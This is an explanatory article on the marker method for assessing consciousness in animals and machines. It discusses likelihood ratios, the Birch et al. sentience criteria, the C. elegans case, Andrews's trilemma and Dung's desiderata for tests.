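# The limits of the marker method for detecting consciousness

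## What the marker method is and how a marker counts as evidence

The marker method is a way of assessing whether an animal, a human infant, an unresponsive patient or a machine is conscious. Researchers pick out features, called markers, that go with conscious experience in adult humans, such as certain kinds of learning, behaviour or brain activity, and check whether the system has them. Finding a marker counts as some evidence of consciousness, but philosophers, neuroscientists and animal researchers disagree about how much evidence it is, and why.

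The marker method exists because the usual evidence of consciousness is not always available. Adult humans can describe their experiences, and their descriptions fit their facial expressions and other behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* points out that this pattern is very hard to explain unless other people have experiences broadly like one's own. Fish and bees cannot give that sort of testimony. A researcher could instead apply a scientific theory of consciousness to bees, but the field has no agreed theory. In The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots*, the philosopher Tim Bayne recalls that he and the neuroscientist Anil Seth listed 22 neurobiological theories in a 2022 review, which he calls highly selective. He adds that the theories disagree even about which systems can be conscious. The preprint *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*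 objects that a lack of consensus does not by itself show that any particular theory is wrong. That is true, but anyone who wanted to use a theory to decide whether bees are conscious would still have to choose one and defend the choice.

### Consciousness, sentience and the distribution question

Researchers use the marker method to look for phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences. If a system is conscious in this sense, there is something it is like to be that system, in the phrase that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous. Jeff Sebo, one of the philosophers who set out the method, defines consciousness the same way in Scientific American's *The Secret to Understanding Animal Consciousness May Be Joy*, and he counts sensory experience as well as pleasure and pain. The word "consciousness" can also mean being awake, or noticing and responding to one's surroundings, and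 many animals are plainly conscious in those senses.

Sentience, in the narrower of its two common uses, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A creature that saw colours but never felt pain, pleasure or anything else good or bad would be conscious but not sentient. Lawmakers and animal welfare scientists mostly talk about sentience because they are concerned with suffering. Evidence that a crab sees is of limited use to them if it has no bearing on whether the crab can feel pain.

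The distribution question is which beings or systems are conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates it from the question of what an animal's experiences are like. Nagel took for granted that a bat has experiences but doubted that anyone could find out what they are like, so a person can hope to answer the distribution question without hoping to answer the other. In *Can a marker approach exclude?*, the philosopher Branding splits the distribution question into which organisms are conscious and which organisms we can know to be conscious. Marker evidence bears on the second of these. A full answer to the first would also identify the organisms that are not conscious, but an answer to the second would not, because there may be organisms about which nobody can know either way.

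### The procedure of Andrews, Birch and Sebo

*Evaluating animal consciousness* (Andrews, Birch and Sebo, 2025), a short essay in *Science*, describes a recent version of the method. According to York University's *Researchers outline new approach for better assessing animal consciousness*, the investigator first chooses one dimension of consciousness, such as feeling pain or seeing an object. The investigator then identifies behavioural and anatomical features that go with that dimension in humans, and looks for evidence that they are present or absent in the target species. Choosing the dimension first matters because a feature that goes with seeing an object may have nothing to do with pain.

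Trace conditioning, which Birch (2020) discusses at length in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, illustrates the steps. In trace conditioning, an animal or a person learns to connect two stimuli separated by a gap, such as a tone and a puff of air at the eye one second later. In experiments by Clark and Squire, people learned the connection only if they were aware of the stimuli and the interval. When a distracting task left them with no reportable awareness afterwards of how the tone and puff were related, they could still learn the connection if the two overlapped in time, but not if there was a gap. That makes learning across a gap a candidate marker of conscious perception. To apply it to bees, one would test whether they can do the right kind of trace conditioning. The human result is fairly solid, but related findings are less secure. Two other groups replicated the finding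 about the gap, but one of them failed to replicate the contrast with overlapping stimuli, and some critics hold that all associative learning in humans needs awareness.

Andrews and colleagues argue that the behaviour of another animal, such as a bee, can count as evidence of conscious experience if humans behave in a similar way and the best explanation of the human behaviour involves conscious experience. This reasoning combines an analogy between species with an inference to the best explanation. Negro and Mudrik call the combination "analogical abduction" and consider it the strongest method for extrapolating consciousness from humans to other systems.

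The inference from trace learning to experience in bees can fail in two ways. In people, an unconscious process may produce trace learning while experience only accompanies it, in which case experience is not part of the best explanation. Or experience may produce trace learning in people while something else produces it in bees.

Andrews and colleagues write that how much a marker should change anyone's confidence "depends on context", and they use language as an example. In humans, talking is a marker of particular kinds of conscious thought and emotion. Large language models also produce fluent talk, and the three philosophers conclude that linguistic behaviour alone is not strong evidence of consciousness in a nonhuman system. In The Transmitter, Bayne likewise calls intelligent linguistic behaviour one of the most trustworthy markers in humans, but notes that few people take a chatbot's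 sentences as a sign that it is conscious.

### What separates a marker from a definition, a proof and a correlate

Experiments on animals mostly measure what an animal can do with information. The philosopher Ned Block introduced the term "access consciousness" for a mental representation's being available for reasoning and for rationally controlling action. He contrasted it with phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. One objection is that animal researchers measure access and then report a finding about experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with a medical comparison. A person can have a fever without influenza, or influenza without a fever, but a fever is still evidence of influenza. Similarly, researchers can use access as a marker of experience without defining experience as access. They need only a reliable link between the two. The link might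 be causal, or one might be part of the other.

The same article compares markers with the outward signs people first used to identify gold. Gold is shiny and malleable, and early investigators collected shiny, malleable samples long before anyone knew about atomic structure. Some of those samples turned out not to be gold. According to the article, even a large set of markers is unlikely to be jointly sufficient for consciousness. The article concedes that people largely agreed about which samples of gold to start with, whereas consciousness researchers disagree about the initial markers as soon as they set verbal report aside.

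In The Transmitter, Bayne compares markers to a detective's clues. A single clue raises the detective's confidence without proving anything, but several clues of different types may together establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. On this view, the objection that a particular marker "doesn't prove" consciousness doesn't count against the method, because its users don't need to claim that it does.

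A neural correlate of consciousness is easy to confuse with a marker. It is brain activity that accompanies experience in the subjects researchers have studied, usually adult humans. Calling it a marker adds the claim that it also indicates experience in some other population. One example is the "global effect", which Bayne describes. It is the brain's response to a break in a larger pattern of tones, such as three rounds of AAAB followed by AAAA, and it appears to require consciousness. The brain also produces a surprise response about 300 milliseconds after a different tone follows a run of identical ones, but Tristan Bekinschtein and his colleagues at Cambridge found that this happens even in unconscious people. Researchers have since found the global effect in newborns, three-month-olds and perhaps fetuses past 35 weeks. Bayne has relied on these data to argue about when consciousness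 begins in human development, but he accepts that a neural response that marks consciousness in adults might not do so in infants. He also thinks that finding the effect in an AI system would be almost no evidence of anything.

Crump and Birch (2022), in *Animal Consciousness*, identify a further weakness in neural evidence from animals. They discuss a study that found different neural activity in crows depending on whether the crow reported a stimulus as seen or unseen. The "report" was a behaviour that the experimenters had conditioned. To connect the neural activity with consciousness, one has to assume that this behaviour is a report of experience, which is already a judgement about a behavioural marker. Dung (2022) allows that neural structures can be evidence of animal consciousness but observes that most progress comes from work on cognition and behaviour, because neural data are hard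 to use.

Something that reliably accompanies experience may be a prerequisite for it or a consequence of it, and either can serve as a marker. Human experience requires an adequate supply of blood to the brain, but a person in dreamless sleep has that too, so a prerequisite is most useful as a marker when it is missing. Telling someone about a dream is a consequence of having had one. Many dreamers tell nobody, so a consequence is most useful when it is present, provided that few other things could have produced it.

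### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, gives this talk of stronger and weaker evidence an exact form. Seth and Dienes recommend Bayesian statistics for research on animal sentience because it lets investigators bring in several sources of evidence and track how the case changes over time. The probability that an investigator gives a hypothesis before considering a finding is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. In this form the rule reads:

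posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

and for the finding that a marker is present,

likelihood ratio = P(marker | conscious) / P(marker | not conscious)

The upright bar means "given that". The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the system is conscious, divided by its probability if the system is not. A ratio above 1 raises the probability that the system is conscious, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

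Suppose an investigator starts with a probability of 0.2 that some species is conscious, and that a conscious species would show the marker with probability 0.8 and a non-conscious one with probability 0.4. If the species has the marker, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.5, which is a probability of about 0.33. A conscious species would lack the marker with probability 0.2 and a non-conscious one with probability 0.6, so if the species lacks it, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3. This lowers the odds from 0.25 to about 0.083, which is a probability of about 0.08.

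Counting species gives the same result. Of 1,000 species that fit the description, 200 would be conscious, and 160 of those would have the marker. Of the 800 that are not conscious, 320 would have it. So 480 species would have the marker, and 160 of these, or a third, would be conscious. Of the 520 without it, 40 would be conscious, or about 8 per cent.

Two features of the example hold generally. First, a marker can be evidence of consciousness without making consciousness probable, and a reader of the animal literature has to keep those two claims apart. Here the marker doubled the odds, but the species was still more likely non-conscious than conscious because the investigator began with a low prior. Second, if finding a marker would raise the probability of consciousness, then establishing that the marker is absent must lower it, at least a little. This is because the prior is an average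 of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each outcome is. In the example, 0.48 × 0.33 plus 0.52 × 0.08 equals 0.2. The two shifts can differ enormously in size, though.

The rule also explains the caveat about language. Before language models, almost nothing non-conscious could hold a conversation, so P(marker | not conscious) was tiny and the ratio was very large. A system trained on vast amounts of human writing will probably converse well whether or not it is conscious. Both probabilities are then high, so the ratio falls towards 1 even though the behaviour is the same.

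### Necessary, sufficient and merely probability-raising markers

Much of the argument about markers relies on counterexamples, either a conscious being without the marker or something with the marker that surely isn't conscious. How much a counterexample weakens the case for a marker depends on what the marker's defenders claimed.

A necessary marker is present in every conscious system, so P(marker | conscious) is 1. If the investigator establishes that such a marker is missing, the posterior drops to zero, whatever the prior was. Finding the marker may be only weak evidence of consciousness, since many non-conscious systems might have it too. A sufficient marker is present only in conscious systems, so P(marker | not conscious) is 0. Finding one shows that the system is conscious. Failing to find one may be only weak evidence against consciousness, if most conscious systems also lack it.

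The table works these cases out for a prior of 0.2. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Marker | Chance of having it if conscious | Chance of having it if not conscious | Posterior if present | Posterior if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-raising (the example above) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Necessary, but common in non-conscious systems | 1 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Sufficient, but rare in conscious systems | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |
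| Worthless | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The third row is close to what happens in hospitals, where doctors treat a severely brain-damaged patient's reliable response to commands as good evidence of consciousness. A patient who doesn't respond may still be conscious but deaf, paralysed or no longer able to understand speech. Even following commands is not strictly sufficient for consciousness, since Birch cites evidence that unconscious subjects sometimes respond to simple verbal commands.

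Most markers belong in the first row. The marker there is missing in a fifth of conscious species and present in two fifths of non-conscious ones, so it is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness. It is still evidence, because finding it raises the probability of consciousness from 0.2 to 0.33, and not finding it lowers the probability to 0.08. A marker is worthless only if conscious and non-conscious species are equally likely to have it, as in the last row. To dismiss a marker, a critic has to argue that non-conscious systems would show it about as often as conscious ones, and one or two counterexamples won't establish that.

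Counterexamples can still greatly weaken the evidence a marker provides by shrinking the ratio. People often learn to avoid something harmful because it hurt, so learned avoidance looks like a promising marker. But Birch points out that experimenters have also found it in rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain and in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. He does not rule out that these systems are conscious, but anyone who thinks they probably aren't has to accept a substantial value for P(marker | not conscious). Learned avoidance on its own is then much weaker evidence of consciousness.

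The words "necessary" and "sufficient" also have a second use in this literature, which is easily confused with the one above. Branding asks whether markers are necessary or merely sufficient for *our attributing* consciousness, which is a question about when a researcher may conclude that a creature is conscious. Someone might think that a large cluster of markers is sufficient for attributing consciousness to octopuses but not for consciousness itself, because they think a non-conscious creature with the same cluster is possible.

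### Where the two probabilities come from

Researchers can measure the accuracy of an influenza test by running it on people whom a separate laboratory method has shown to have the virus or not. Nobody can do the same with a test for consciousness in animals or machines, because there is no separate method for establishing which of them are conscious. Bayne, Seth and colleagues, in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, say that a key challenge for the field is to develop validated tests that apply to many different systems.

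The human trace conditioning studies compare people who were aware of a relation between two stimuli with people who missed it, but all of them were fully conscious. From these studies, we can estimate how often a person learns across the gap with and without awareness of the relation. For bees, we need the probability that they would learn across the gap if they were conscious, and the probability that they would do so if they had no experiences at all. A wholly non-conscious insect might have evolved some other mechanism for learning across the gap, and we cannot estimate how likely that is from the human data. Browning and Veit, in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, call this the indicator validity problem. Researchers develop indicators from the difference between conscious and unconscious processing in humans, and then apply them to the difference between conscious and non-conscious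 organisms.

The denominator of the ratio, the probability of finding the marker in something that isn't conscious, is harder to estimate than the numerator, partly because "not conscious" includes such different things. The probability of trace conditioning is roughly zero among stones and thermostats, but it might be quite high among non-conscious animals that have a million neurons and need to find flowers, if any such animals exist. The second group is the relevant one for a bee, but nobody has a sample of it from which to estimate the probability.

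In practice, people supply the figures by judgement. De Weerd (2024), in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, proposes that theorists give each marker a weight. He illustrates this with global workspace theory, according to which a mental content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to systems such as those for memory, planning and speech. A system with the full human-style broadcasting structure might get 0.9, and one with only simple information sharing 0.2. De Weerd calls these figures likelihoods, but they are probabilities that the system is conscious given the marker. In Bayes' rule, those are posteriors, which already incorporate a prior. He agrees with earlier work by Dung and Newen that no algorithm can fully determine such weights and that subject experts should judge them.

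Experts can differ a great deal. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built a Bayesian model for assessing AI systems and ran it on current language models under several sets of assumptions. The probabilities of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how the user interprets the evidence and which theories the user finds credible. This range measures how much the result changes with the inputs, and Chandaria and colleagues warn against treating it as an empirical estimate.

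Birch sorts methods for detecting consciousness by how much theory they assume. In a theory-heavy approach, researchers apply a complete, well-confirmed theory of human consciousness to the disputed case. In a theory-neutral approach, they assume no theory and argue from similarities between humans and other animals, using analogy and inference to the best explanation. In Birch's own theory-light approach, they assume only that conscious perception of a stimulus aids a cluster of cognitive abilities, and they draw their markers from that cluster.

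How strongly a result counts as evidence depends on the researcher's theoretical commitments. Suppose that bees pass a well-designed test of trace conditioning. A researcher who is certain that consciousness requires a cortex gives bees, which lack one, a prior probability of zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise it. For a theory-light researcher, the same result is modest evidence that bees are conscious. She would next want to know whether bees have the other abilities in the cluster, such as quickly relearning a rule after an experimenter reverses it.

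## How the choice of markers changes the verdict

A researcher who has tested bees for trace conditioning and wants more evidence has to decide what else to test. One widely discussed starting point is the list of eight criteria in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021). The team, based at the London School of Economics, drew up the list for the British government, which was considering whether animal welfare law should cover invertebrates such as octopuses and crabs. They used the criteria to assess more than 300 studies, and the government then extended its animal sentience bill to crabs, lobsters and other decapods.

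### The eight criteria

| Criterion | What researchers look for | Why it is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Receptors that respond to harmful stimuli | They begin the process that leads to much human pain, so having them makes pain slightly more probable |
| Integrative brain regions | Regions that combine information from different senses | Sentience in humans and other mammals depends on regions of this kind |
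| Integrated nociception | Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Without them, a signal of harm might set off a reflex and go no further |
| Analgesia | The animal's own neurotransmitters, or drugs such as painkillers, change its response to harm | The chemical may work by changing what the animal feels |
| Motivational trade-offs | The animal weighs a harm against a reward | Weighing the two suggests central processing and a common scale of value |
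| Flexible self-protection | The animal guards, rubs or tends an injury | It probably represents where on its body the harm is |
| Associative learning | The animal connects a neutral stimulus with a harmful one, or learns a new way to avoid harm | Feelings plausibly help animals to learn, and some kinds of learning seem to need awareness in humans |
| Analgesia preference | An injured animal learns to seek out a painkiller, or puts it ahead of needs such as food | It behaves as if the drug brings relief |

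Birch and colleagues count how many criteria an animal meets with high or very high confidence. Seven or eight amount to "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six to "strong", three or four to "substantial" and two to "some". If the animal meets one or none, its sentience is "unknown or unlikely", depending on whether researchers have never looked for the other features or have shown them to be absent. They want the law to treat an animal as sentient if it meets five or more criteria.

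The team was revising an older list of seven criteria for pain, which a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics published in 1991 and researchers cite as Smith and Boyd. In the team's journal article, *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) object that some of these criteria are too narrow and others too easy to meet. Smith and Boyd looked for opioid receptors, but an invertebrate might dampen pain with other chemicals. They also accepted any response that, like a human's, serves to avoid or limit damage. A person who touches a hot stove starts to pull away before feeling pain, so the same movement is poor evidence that an animal feels pain.

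### One worm, three lists

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, is a useful test of these lists because most researchers presume it isn't conscious. Irvine (2022), in *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*, finds that it meets three of the eight criteria, enough for "substantial evidence of sentience": it has nociceptors, chemicals such as opiates change its response to harm, and it shows associative learning. Irvine still concludes that the worm probably isn't sentient, because it fails many of the other criteria, including sensory integration, which she considers central. The biologist Meghan Barrett argues that this failure isn't due to a lack of research, since scientists have mapped the worm's entire nervous system.

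The worm does better on Smith and Boyd's list, meeting roughly five of the seven criteria. It has nociceptors, the receptors that detect harmful stimuli. Opiates alter its responses, which satisfies the criterion about painkillers and suggests that it also has something like opioid receptors, a separate criterion. It moves to avoid harm, and it can associate a harmless event with a harmful one. The two criteria it misses both concern higher brain centres.

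Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, start from a different idea of what consciousness is for. They think that it gives an animal a survey of its body and surroundings, across all the senses, which the animal uses for complex decisions. Their six indicators are:

- goal-directed behaviour, together with learning based on a model of the world
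- brain structures and activity suited to combining the senses
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own mental states, along with related psychological measurements
- episodic memory, meaning memory of what happened, where and when
- susceptibility to illusions and to images that flip between two interpretations
- certain visual and spatial behaviours

None of Irvine's three findings about the worm would count as a marker on this list. The list doesn't include nociceptors or responses to painkillers, and simple associative learning isn't enough for goal-directed behaviour, which also requires an animal to adjust when a reward loses its value or when its action no longer produces the reward.

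| List | What it is meant to detect | What the worm meets |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and Boyd | Pain, mainly in vertebrates | About 5 of 7 |
| Birch and colleagues | Pain, in any animal | 3 of 8 |
| Pennartz and colleagues | A multisensory survey of the world | 0 of 6, on these findings |

Irvine gives only the middle tally. The other two are rough because they apply her findings to the other lists. But all three rows use the same facts about the worm, and the tallies differ by far too much for errors in scoring to explain.

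### Four choices behind a list

The emphasis on pain explains most of the gap between the last two rows. In *Animal sentience research*, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) reply to critics of this emphasis that pain has a special place in ethics and welfare law, and that researchers have studied it more than any other feeling. Those are good reasons for a government report to concentrate on pain, but they don't make pain a good proxy for consciousness in general, and the team says it never meant to imply that every sentient animal feels pain. An animal that saw vividly but felt no pain could do badly on the eight criteria and well on the six indicators. Still, markers of pain and markers of sentience in general overlap somewhat. In *Sentience in decapods*, Woodruff (2022) thinks sensory integration, trade-offs, flexible self-protection and associative learning could all serve as criteria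 for sentience generally.

A count also depends on how finely someone divides the criteria. Suppose that an animal has nociceptors, integrative brain regions and pathways between the two, and that both its own neurotransmitters and painkillers change its response to injury. It meets four of the eight criteria. But Smith and Boyd listed the body's own opioid system and the effect of painkillers separately, and if we split the analgesia criterion in the same way, the animal meets five. We could also go in the other direction. Irvine points out that an animal with pathways from nociceptors to integrative regions must have the nociceptors and the regions, so those three criteria could reasonably become one. Keeping the grade boundaries where they are gives:

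| How we divide the criteria | Criteria met | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| As Birch and colleagues do | 4 of 8 | Substantial |
| With analgesia split in two | 5 of 9 | Strong |
| With the first three criteria merged | 2 of 6 | Some |

On the same experimental evidence, this animal qualifies for legal protection under one version of the list and is two grades lower under another. To avoid counting very similar behaviours as independent evidence, Crump and colleagues combined two entries from an earlier list by Sneddon and others: one for animals that give themselves painkillers and one for animals that give something up to get them. Irvine thinks that a lot of duplication remains. An animal that learns to dose itself with a painkiller also shows associative learning, and presumably that painkillers affect its behaviour, so one experiment can satisfy three criteria.

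The team accepts some redundancy because a long and varied list makes it more likely that someone has tested at least a few of the criteria in a neglected species. The team also doesn't want to rely entirely on one or two markers when experts disagree about which are best. These are sensible reasons to collect many kinds of evidence, but weaker reasons to add them up as though each were worth one point.

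How strict each test is matters just as much, and the worm's score of three could fall if the tests were harder. Several commentators objected that the learning criterion accepts simple classical conditioning with overlapping stimuli, which humans can probably manage without awareness. In response, Crump and colleagues drafted a version that requires more, such as learning from the results of one's own actions. If the worm can't do that, its score falls to two. Irvine suggests counting analgesia only when the drug changes flexible behaviour, since any animal with a system for detecting harm seems to also have one for damping the signal. The worm's score could then easily drop to one, and its grade from "substantial" to "unknown or unlikely".

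A looser reading of the trade-off criterion would help the worm. Dung (2022) reports in *Assessing tests of animal consciousness* that Irvine had earlier argued that the worm makes simple motivational trade-offs, and that she took this as evidence that such trade-offs don't indicate consciousness. Yet in her comments on the eight criteria, she ranks trade-offs as the most informative. The two positions are compatible only if the criterion demands more than the worm can do. Crump and colleagues do set a more demanding standard. They require an animal to weigh harm and reward on a common scale, with enough flexibility to rule out one stimulus merely suppressing a reflex to another, which happens even in sea anemones. Researchers still have to judge how much flexibility is enough.

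The last choice is how many markers to require. Pennartz and colleagues set no cut-off and propose an overall graded score, somewhat like the scale doctors use to rate a coma. Birch and colleagues call their own grades a rule of thumb. They decline to give the criteria numerical weights because the numbers would be partly arbitrary, but counting the criteria weights them equally, so nociceptors count as much as a preference for painkillers, which they regard as much more compelling. The labels have also changed. A later reassessment, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*, describes five out of eight for squid as "substantial" evidence, which would have been "strong" under the 2021 scheme.

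*Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, by Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, defends the threshold of five criteria with a historical comparison. The United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to many birds in 1970. Fischer and colleagues estimate that birds would have met three of the eight criteria on the evidence available in 1969. If that decision was right, a threshold of five can't be too low. They point out that the idea of birds as automata was much more respectable then, which counts against the reply that we approve of the decision because birds always seemed likely to be sentient. Another difficulty is that people now judge the decision knowing what fifty more years of research found. The argument, if it works, is about when to take precautions, and Fischer and colleagues say explicitly that meeting five criteria needn't make sentience more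 likely than not.

### Andrews's trilemma

Kristin Andrews, one of the three philosophers behind the *Science* essay, thinks that the worm creates a problem for the whole method. In a 2024 paper, which Andrews, in *New paper in Mind & Language*, summarises, she presents it as a trilemma. Her argument starts from three premises:

1. The marker method tells researchers to become more confident that an animal is conscious when they find markers in it.
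2. *C. elegans* has several of the markers on a leading list.
3. Many researchers presume that *C. elegans* is not conscious.

According to Andrews, researchers must accept that the worm is conscious, reject those markers, or, as she does, reject the method as a way of answering the distribution question.

A researcher can accept the premises without choosing any of these options, because it is possible to become more confident that the worm is conscious and still doubt it strongly. Suppose the researcher initially gives the worm a 0.01 probability of being conscious, and its three markers together are ten times as probable if it is conscious as if it isn't. The probability rises to about 0.09. Suppose also that the worm's lack of sensory integration is five times as probable if it isn't conscious as if it is. The probability then falls to about 0.02. These figures are invented, but they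 show that it is coherent to count the markers as real evidence and still think the worm is probably not conscious. The label "substantial evidence" is flawed because it sounds like a verdict.

Crump and colleagues say that the grades are defaults that anyone may depart from for a reason, and that the worm's other failures could be one such reason. They also note that Andrews and Irvine drew opposite conclusions from the same case, with Andrews taking the worm's results as a sign that it may be sentient. Because the scheme allows both responses, it helps people organise their disagreement about the worm but doesn't settle it.

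A researcher who rejects a marker only because the worm has it has assumed that the worm isn't conscious, and no discovery about the worm could then count as evidence that it is. Crump and colleagues come close to this mistake when they object to criteria that animals without a central nervous system can meet, on the grounds that those animals are unlikely to be sentient. Dung allows researchers to check markers against subjects that almost everyone considers non-conscious, such as plants or spinal cords cut off from the brain, but he adds that if one of these subjects kept passing tests that the others failed, researchers should begin to question whether it lacks consciousness. The objection to simple conditioning is stronger because it comes from studies of people.

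Andrews argues that the distribution question needs a secure theory of consciousness, and that researchers would reach one sooner by assuming that all animals are conscious. Crump and colleagues agree that a yes or no answer would require a more secure theory, though they aim to say how confident anyone should be given the present evidence. So the reply about small rises in probability saves the method from absurd results about worms, but it also concedes that the method doesn't sort animals into conscious and non-conscious, which is a good part of what Andrews wanted.

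Andrews (2022) also makes the bolder claim, in *All Animals are Conscious*, that the method "all but guarantees a positive answer" for any animal that researchers choose to study, including sponges. This looks false if the list of markers is fixed. Birch and colleagues found that jellyfish and sea anemones don't convincingly meet any of the team's criteria. Andrews's claim is more plausible if the list can grow.

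### How lists grow

Andrews (2022), in *Does the sentience framework imply all animals are sentient?*, calls the eight criteria "just the tip of the iceberg". She says researchers find the rest through a dynamic marker approach, in which one set of markers leads to the next. Kaufmann (2024), in *All animals are conscious in their own way*, explains the two kinds of marker involved. Initial markers are the features that make people see a mind in the first place, such as language, emotional expression and responding to others. Derived markers are other behaviours, brain structures or chemicals that scientists find alongside the initial markers and add to the list. Scientists can then look for these in animals that have none of the earlier markers.

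Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*, a summary of Andrews's 2024 paper, gives two examples of how markers are added. People laugh when they are happy, and rats make ultrasonic chirps that researchers think express a similar emotion, so chirping is added to the cluster of markers. In humans, the hormone oxytocin plays a part in social bonding and learning. *C. elegans* has a related chemical, nemotocin, which is involved in learning and mating, so nemotocin counts as another marker for the worm.

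Evidence can weaken a good deal along a chain of associations. Oxytocin goes with bonding in people, and bonding in people goes with feelings. Nemotocin, a similar molecule in worms, might affect mating and learning as oxytocin does, but without any feeling. To count it as evidence of consciousness, researchers have to show that worms without experiences would be less likely to have it, and its resemblance to a human hormone doesn't show that. Adding weak markers is harmless if researchers give them little weight. But if they count markers, as in the grading scheme, each added marker gives the worm another chance to raise its score.

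Andrews also argues that this process can only raise confidence, because no accepted marker counts against consciousness. Researchers might cite the lack of a central nervous system, or having very few neurons, but she thinks this would assume they already know what kind of nervous system consciousness needs. Her claim can't be quite right, since establishing that a marker is absent has to lower confidence a little, but it is partly accurate about how researchers use markers in practice. In the 2021 scheme, an animal that passes three tests and clearly fails five gets the same headline grade as one that passes three and has never taken the others, although Birch and colleagues advise more caution about the second animal.

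The approach is also open to selection bias, in the choice of both features and animals. If researchers start with the features that make people see a mind, they start with familiar ones, and may overlook an animal whose experiences show in unfamiliar ways. Birch and colleagues acknowledge a bias in the choice of animals. They never had high confidence that any group they reviewed failed a criterion, and they explain that octopuses, crabs and the other groups were reviewed because they already seemed plausible candidates for sentience.

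Wound-tending in an octopus is equally good evidence of consciousness whether researchers chose the species because it seemed promising or picked it at random. But if they study only promising species, they won't learn how common wound-tending is among animals that probably aren't conscious, which they need to know to estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Work on *C. elegans* is valuable partly because it helps provide this information, whatever one concludes about the worm itself.

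### Dung's desiderata

Dung proposes choosing tests by eight desiderata, features that make a test better evidence of consciousness. A test can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree, so it may be weak in one respect and strong in another.

Three of Dung's criteria concern the analogy with humans. The behaviour should resemble what humans do in the same situation, it should be more than a simple reflex, and human experiments should show that it depends on consciousness. The third criterion is needed because people can do quite flexible things unconsciously, such as driving while sleepwalking. Dung argues that it is simpler to suppose that the same behaviour in people and animals has one cause rather than two. But if people sometimes produce the behaviour unconsciously, it already has two causes, and the animal might have only the unconscious one.

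Dung thinks an even better test is one in which conscious and unconscious perception have opposite effects. Ben-Haim and colleagues ran such a test with rhesus monkeys and people. A cue appeared on one side of a screen, and a target then always appeared on the other side. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, people and monkeys learned the rule and found the target faster than they did with an uninformative cue. When it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds, both were slower than with the uninformative cue. The people reported seeing the long cues but not the short ones. Since the monkeys showed the same reversal, Dung thinks it very likely that they too perceived the long cues consciously and the short ones unconsciously.

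Three more criteria for a good test come from theories of consciousness. A test is better if passing it requires selective attention, the integration of many kinds of information, or metacognition. Archer fish provide an example of selective attention. They respond faster to a target when a cue has just shown where it will probably appear, and slower if the target comes too long after the cue. Attention in mammals works the same way.

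The remaining two improve tests that are already good. Researchers should change whether the subject perceives a stimulus consciously while changing the stimulus itself as little as possible. The monkey experiment doesn't fully do this, because a 17-millisecond cue is also a weaker signal, and weaker signals may simply be harder to learn from. Dung recommends masking, in which a second image follows so closely that people never consciously see the first. Researchers should also check whether different markers occur together. If several abilities depend on consciousness, species that have one should tend to have the others, and conditions that switch one off should switch off the rest.

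Dung's standards give reasons to discount two of the three markers found in *C. elegans*, its response to opiates and its capacity for simple conditioning. The opiates change movements that are close to reflexes, and people can probably undergo simple conditioning unconsciously. Irvine reached a similar judgement about the worm, but Dung's reasons assume nothing about worms and would apply equally to the same markers in a monkey.

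High standards leave less evidence. When Dung wrote, the monkey study was the only one that met his standard of opposite effects, and Crump and colleagues left such requirements out of their criteria because almost no invertebrate studies could satisfy them. The desiderata also favour clever animals and animals that behave like people, so Dung holds that passing a test should raise confidence more than failing it should lower it. Three of the eight desiderata are only as good as the theories behind them, and Dung expects them to change as those theories do. A researcher who thinks that attention and consciousness can each occur without the other will give less weight to the archer fish evidence.

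## The theories of consciousness behind the markers

Many markers besides the archer fish's shifts of attention depend on theories of consciousness. Sometimes researchers take a marker directly from a theory. In other cases the theory is harder to see because the researchers tried not to rely on one.

### From a theory to a marker

Theories of consciousness usually start from studies of people. Researchers compare cases where someone reports seeing a stimulus with cases where the brain processes the stimulus but the person does not report seeing it, and theorists propose a mechanism to explain the difference. To get a marker, a researcher has to describe that mechanism in terms that could apply to a bee or a computer, then find something observable that depends on it.

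According to global workspace theory, the brain broadcasts conscious contents to many systems at once. Irvine (2021), in *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker*, explains that someone who accepts this theory can look for brain activity that reflects the broadcast, or for behaviour that would be impossible without it. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious if the person or animal is aware of being in it, for instance by having a thought about it. Signs that an animal can represent its own mental states would then be markers of consciousness.

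Recurrent processing theory attributes conscious perception to feedback within the brain's sensory systems. In vision, signals first sweep forward through visual areas that extract features of the stimulus, but the theory holds that the person consciously sees it only if higher areas send signals back to lower ones. The obvious marker is this feedback, which researchers would look for in the brain rather than in behaviour.

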